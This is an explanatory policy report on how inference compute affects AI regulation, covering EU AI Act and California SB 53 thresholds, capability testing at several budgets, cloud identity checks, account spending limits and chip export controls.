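The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ training operations, or 10 trillion trillion. Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 51*, any general-purpose model above that figure is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". Its developer must notify the Commission, then assess and reduce the model's "systemic risks". The Commission can also apply these rules to a smaller model because of its abilities or impact. The Commission's *Recital 111* gives wide reach in the EU market as one possible reason, so a smaller model with millions of users might qualify, but one that a single customer runs a million times probably would not.

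Inference matters more once a developer starts testing a model. Most of the relevant companies have signed the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) on how to meet their duties, according to the European Commission. Under the code, they should take into account the reasonably foreseeable computing resources available at inference. Their tests must also match the means of people who might misuse the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives examples from developers' reports, such as flexible token limits in hacking tests and results for five tries in tests on weapons of mass destruction. Five tries would almost certainly miss something a model can do only once in a thousand tries.

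The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order developers to withdraw them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August.

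*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. It describes an open letter whose signatories want the EU to check developers' figures on compute use, because the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Checking would take more staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

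### California and Congress

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. Developers must publish a report before deploying a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" one. Lowering a model's price or raising its token limit does not change its weights, so it probably would not count as a modification.

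SB 53 does cover some cases where companies run models internally. Large developers, which the law defines partly by revenue, must assess the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. They normally send the state a summary every three months.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers single disasters better than many small harms. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If agents stole $20,000 from each of 100,000 victims, the total would be $2 billion, but a court might not treat the thefts as one incident.

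No federal law fills these gaps. Transformer reported in December 2026 on three major proposals in Congress, which would create a regulator able to evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones. Their main provisions cover models and developers, not how much inference a customer buys, so the amount of inference would matter mainly in how much evaluators choose to use in their tests.

### What follows if capability comes from running

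Ord considers what would happen if most further progress came from using more inference after a model's release. Stolen or open weights would matter somewhat less, because a person who got them for free would still have to pay to run the model. If each job took 100 times as much inference, running the model could cost far more than the weights are worth. But Ord acknowledges an exception for someone who needs only a few very good answers, for example about a weapon. That person could afford the inference, and a wider range of models would be good enough.

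The first AI systems to do a job as well as people might also cost more to run than people are paid to do it. If so, governments and safety researchers could study these systems before companies used them widely.

Training thresholds would also become less effective. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations uses 10,000 times the usual inference and performs like one trained with 10²⁷. Ord cites an estimate that ten times the inference improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times the training. Four tenfold increases would then match 81 to 10,000 times the training, so the example's thousandfold gain is possible. However, the gains often stop after a few tenfold increases. Ord does not want to abandon thresholds, because the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training.

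*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tested this argument on published benchmark results. On graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models trained with 10²⁵ reached with 111,300. That is about 14 times as many, although the article gives a ratio equivalent to 25. If the ratio of 14 held for each tenfold increase in training compute, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would need nearly 3,000 times the tokens to match one trained with 10²⁷.

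But scores levelled off well before such extremes in every period Ruiloba Portilla examined, and models with more training did better at every token budget. Extra inference was also a poorer substitute for training on some hard tasks. In a test of scientific programming, the larger of two OpenAI models gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller one. A model just below a threshold can therefore sometimes match one just above it, but it is unlikely to match one trained with 1,000 times the compute.

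### Inference inside training

EU rules count the computation used to generate an answer toward a model's training total if a developer trains the model on that answer, but not if the answer only goes to a customer. The European Commission (2025) tells developers to include the computation used to generate private synthetic data, even for examples they throw away, so a developer who generates 100 answers and keeps ten would count all 100.

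Running a model takes about two operations per token for each weight in use. A model that uses 50 billion weights would have to generate 100 trillion tokens of training data to add 10²⁵ operations.

Distillation can transfer a lot of ability while adding little to the count, because the guidelines leave out the computing that trained the teacher. Anthropic does not publish Claude's size, but if the model uses 500 billion weights for each token, the 755 billion tokens estimated earlier for Alibaba's alleged campaign would add about 7.6 × 10²³ operations, less than 8% of the EU threshold.

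Using inference during training could also speed up progress. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It searched through possible moves to improve on its first guesses, trained on the results, and repeated this over 29 million games. Its final rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players, so training had turned much of the slow search into quick judgement.

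Ord is unsure whether the same process would work as well for language models. If it did, the computing would still count toward the training threshold, but a company could have a much stronger model in-house before outsiders knew what it could do. EU developers must notify the Commission once they know a model will pass the threshold, but the notice does not reveal the model's abilities. California's regular summaries of internal risk fit this case better.

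### How falling prices change the argument

Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks falls by a factor of 73 a year. Another way of averaging the data, without one unusual group of models, gives 27. Suppose the first system to match a person at some job costs 100 times the person's wage:

| Yearly fall in cost | Time until the system costs the same as the person |
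|---|---|
| 9 times (Epoch AI's slowest case) | 25 months |
| 27 times | 17 months |
| 73 times | 13 months |

A year or two would help governments, but it is not long enough to write a law and build an agency to enforce it. The cost of running open weights is a reason to worry less about them, but falling prices soon remove that obstacle. Stolen weights are a partial exception, because much of the fall in prices comes from newer models that do more with each token, and a thief still has the old model.

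Cheap inference therefore undermines the reassuring parts of Ord's argument, which concern open weights and the high cost of the first systems. But it strengthens his warning about thresholds, because more users can afford enough inference to reach the limit of what a model can do.

### Testing at several budgets

*The Inference Gap*, a paper by Caparelli Piochi presented at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes adding three requirements to the EU's code of practice. Developers would have to declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one request, run dangerous-capability tests at that budget, and keep records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses for auditors to inspect.

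The main example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 after training with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the EU threshold. This is good evidence that a model below the threshold can match a leading one. But both models reason at length, so the result is only weak evidence that inference made up for less training.

A declared budget per request is also a poor measure of total computation, because a customer can send a million requests. Caparelli Piochi notes that an agent may call a model hundreds of times for one task, but the proposed declaration covers a single call. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a recommended budget but cannot make anyone keep to it.

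At the same conference, Noam Brown's *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* called for graphs of performance against compute instead of single scores, and for companies' safety frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use. For long attempts, producing these graphs costs little more than testing at the largest budget, because evaluators can record each run's progress as it passes the smaller budgets. Five attempts at each of 200 tasks would cost $40,000 at $40 per attempt, the earlier estimate for 50 million tokens of Claude Opus 5.

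Testing the effect of many tries is much more expensive. After *n* failures in a row, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures, which would cost $120,000 for one task. Evaluators could do this for a few especially dangerous tasks but not for hundreds.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Position* that evaluators set the limit by estimating what a person with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, rather than the most it could ever do. A test for misuse by a small gang might then allow $10,000 of inference, while one for misuse by a state might allow millions of dollars.

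### Identity checks for large cloud customers

Governments could also regulate the supply of inference directly. One proposal would make cloud companies verify who their large customers are, as banks do. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, called for such checks on foreign customers who trained powerful models, but not on those who only ran them.

Many harmful uses need too little hardware to stand out. These estimates use the earlier figures for the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro:

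| Work finished in one day | GPUs at full load | GPUs at 30% load |
|---|---|---|
| 12,400 social media posts | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| An attack on 10,000 targets, at 5 million tokens each | 7 | 23 |
| A search for flaws in one's own software, with 1,000 runs of 50 million tokens | 7 | 23 |
| 143,000 runs of 50 million tokens | 1,000 | 3,300 |

A model this large needs several GPUs just to hold its weights, so the smallest figure is not realistic for a private machine. Even so, a check on customers with over 100 GPUs would apply only to the last row. A much lower limit would cover many ordinary businesses and still not separate the attacker from the defender, because both need the same seven GPUs.

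Identity checks would make it harder for a sanctioned company or a foreign agency to rent a thousand GPUs under a false name, and would help investigators trace a customer after an attack. Unlike monitoring by model developers, they would still work when a customer runs an open-weight model on rented hardware. But a customer could rent 50 GPUs from each of 20 companies and stay under a limit of 100 unless the companies shared records. Ord expects inference to make customer checks less effective because many smaller suppliers can provide it.

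The checks would be a small burden for a large security company, which already signs contracts in its own name. Independent researchers would have more trouble, especially if they work abroad or need privacy. Goemans and colleagues also cite an objection that such checks are incompatible with privacy rules.

### Monitoring and limits on accounts

Companies that serve closed models can read customers' requests, so they can catch a small but plainly criminal operation that a cloud company would miss. Users can avoid detection by switching to an open-weight model or, as in the alleged distillation campaigns, by splitting their work across many accounts.

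Spending limits can slow honest users more than criminals. Suppose unverified accounts can spend $1,000 a day, and a search for software flaws costs $40,000. A lawful user with one account needs 40 days. A criminal who buys 40 false accounts at $10 each can finish in a day, and the accounts add only $400, or 1%, to the cost.

Higher limits for verified customers would remove most of that disadvantage and allow stricter limits for everyone else. But volunteer maintainers and independent researchers might wait weeks for approval or fail to qualify, while large companies would get access quickly. Model companies also need to link accounts that belong to one person, as Anthropic now tries to do.

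Cloud companies that rent out bare hardware have less information. Goemans and colleagues think monitoring content on that hardware might require advances in confidential computing, which protects data during processing. They doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially practical. These companies could instead look for unusual amounts of computing, but heavy inference may soon be too common to stand out.

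### Export controls on chips

Export controls limit how many chips a country can buy, and therefore how many copies of any model it can run. They work just as well against open-weight models, and they affect people who own their hardware, which cloud identity checks would not. They would matter most for work that needs thousands of GPUs for weeks, such as generating training data or running a team of 10,000 agents, and would do little to stop an operation that needs seven GPUs.

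Controls on training chips may not cover the chips best suited to inference, which often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China under earlier US limits, had much less arithmetic speed than the H100 but faster memory. A control aimed at inference would have to limit memory speed too.

Buyers can also rent chips in other countries or use a larger number of older chips. Both options raise the price of inference, which protects some targets. In the earlier example of smart contracts, a check cost about 4 cents and one in 1,425 succeeded, so a thief needed about $57 per success to break even. If inference cost ten times as much, the thief would need $570. Contracts holding $100 would no longer be worth checking, but those holding more than $570 still would.

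Export controls harm lawful users most widely because they apply to a whole country. A hospital or a team repairing software used worldwide pays the same higher price for scarce chips as an intelligence agency, but the agency is more likely to get them. If the team finds fewer flaws in that software, users in the exporting country are less safe too.

### Combining the signals

Goemans and colleagues think cloud monitoring is most promising when companies combine several signals. A sudden rise in inference could justify reviewing a customer's records if an automatic filter had also flagged dangerous content, unless the customer was verified and the work fitted its known business. A security company could then run thousands of agents against its own software without interruption, but the cloud company would look more closely at an unknown customer running them against strangers' networks. This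 works only if a cloud company can see both signals, and it would see neither from a group running an open-weight model on its own machines. Goemans and colleagues therefore also recommend measures to limit the damage from misuse that isn't prevented.
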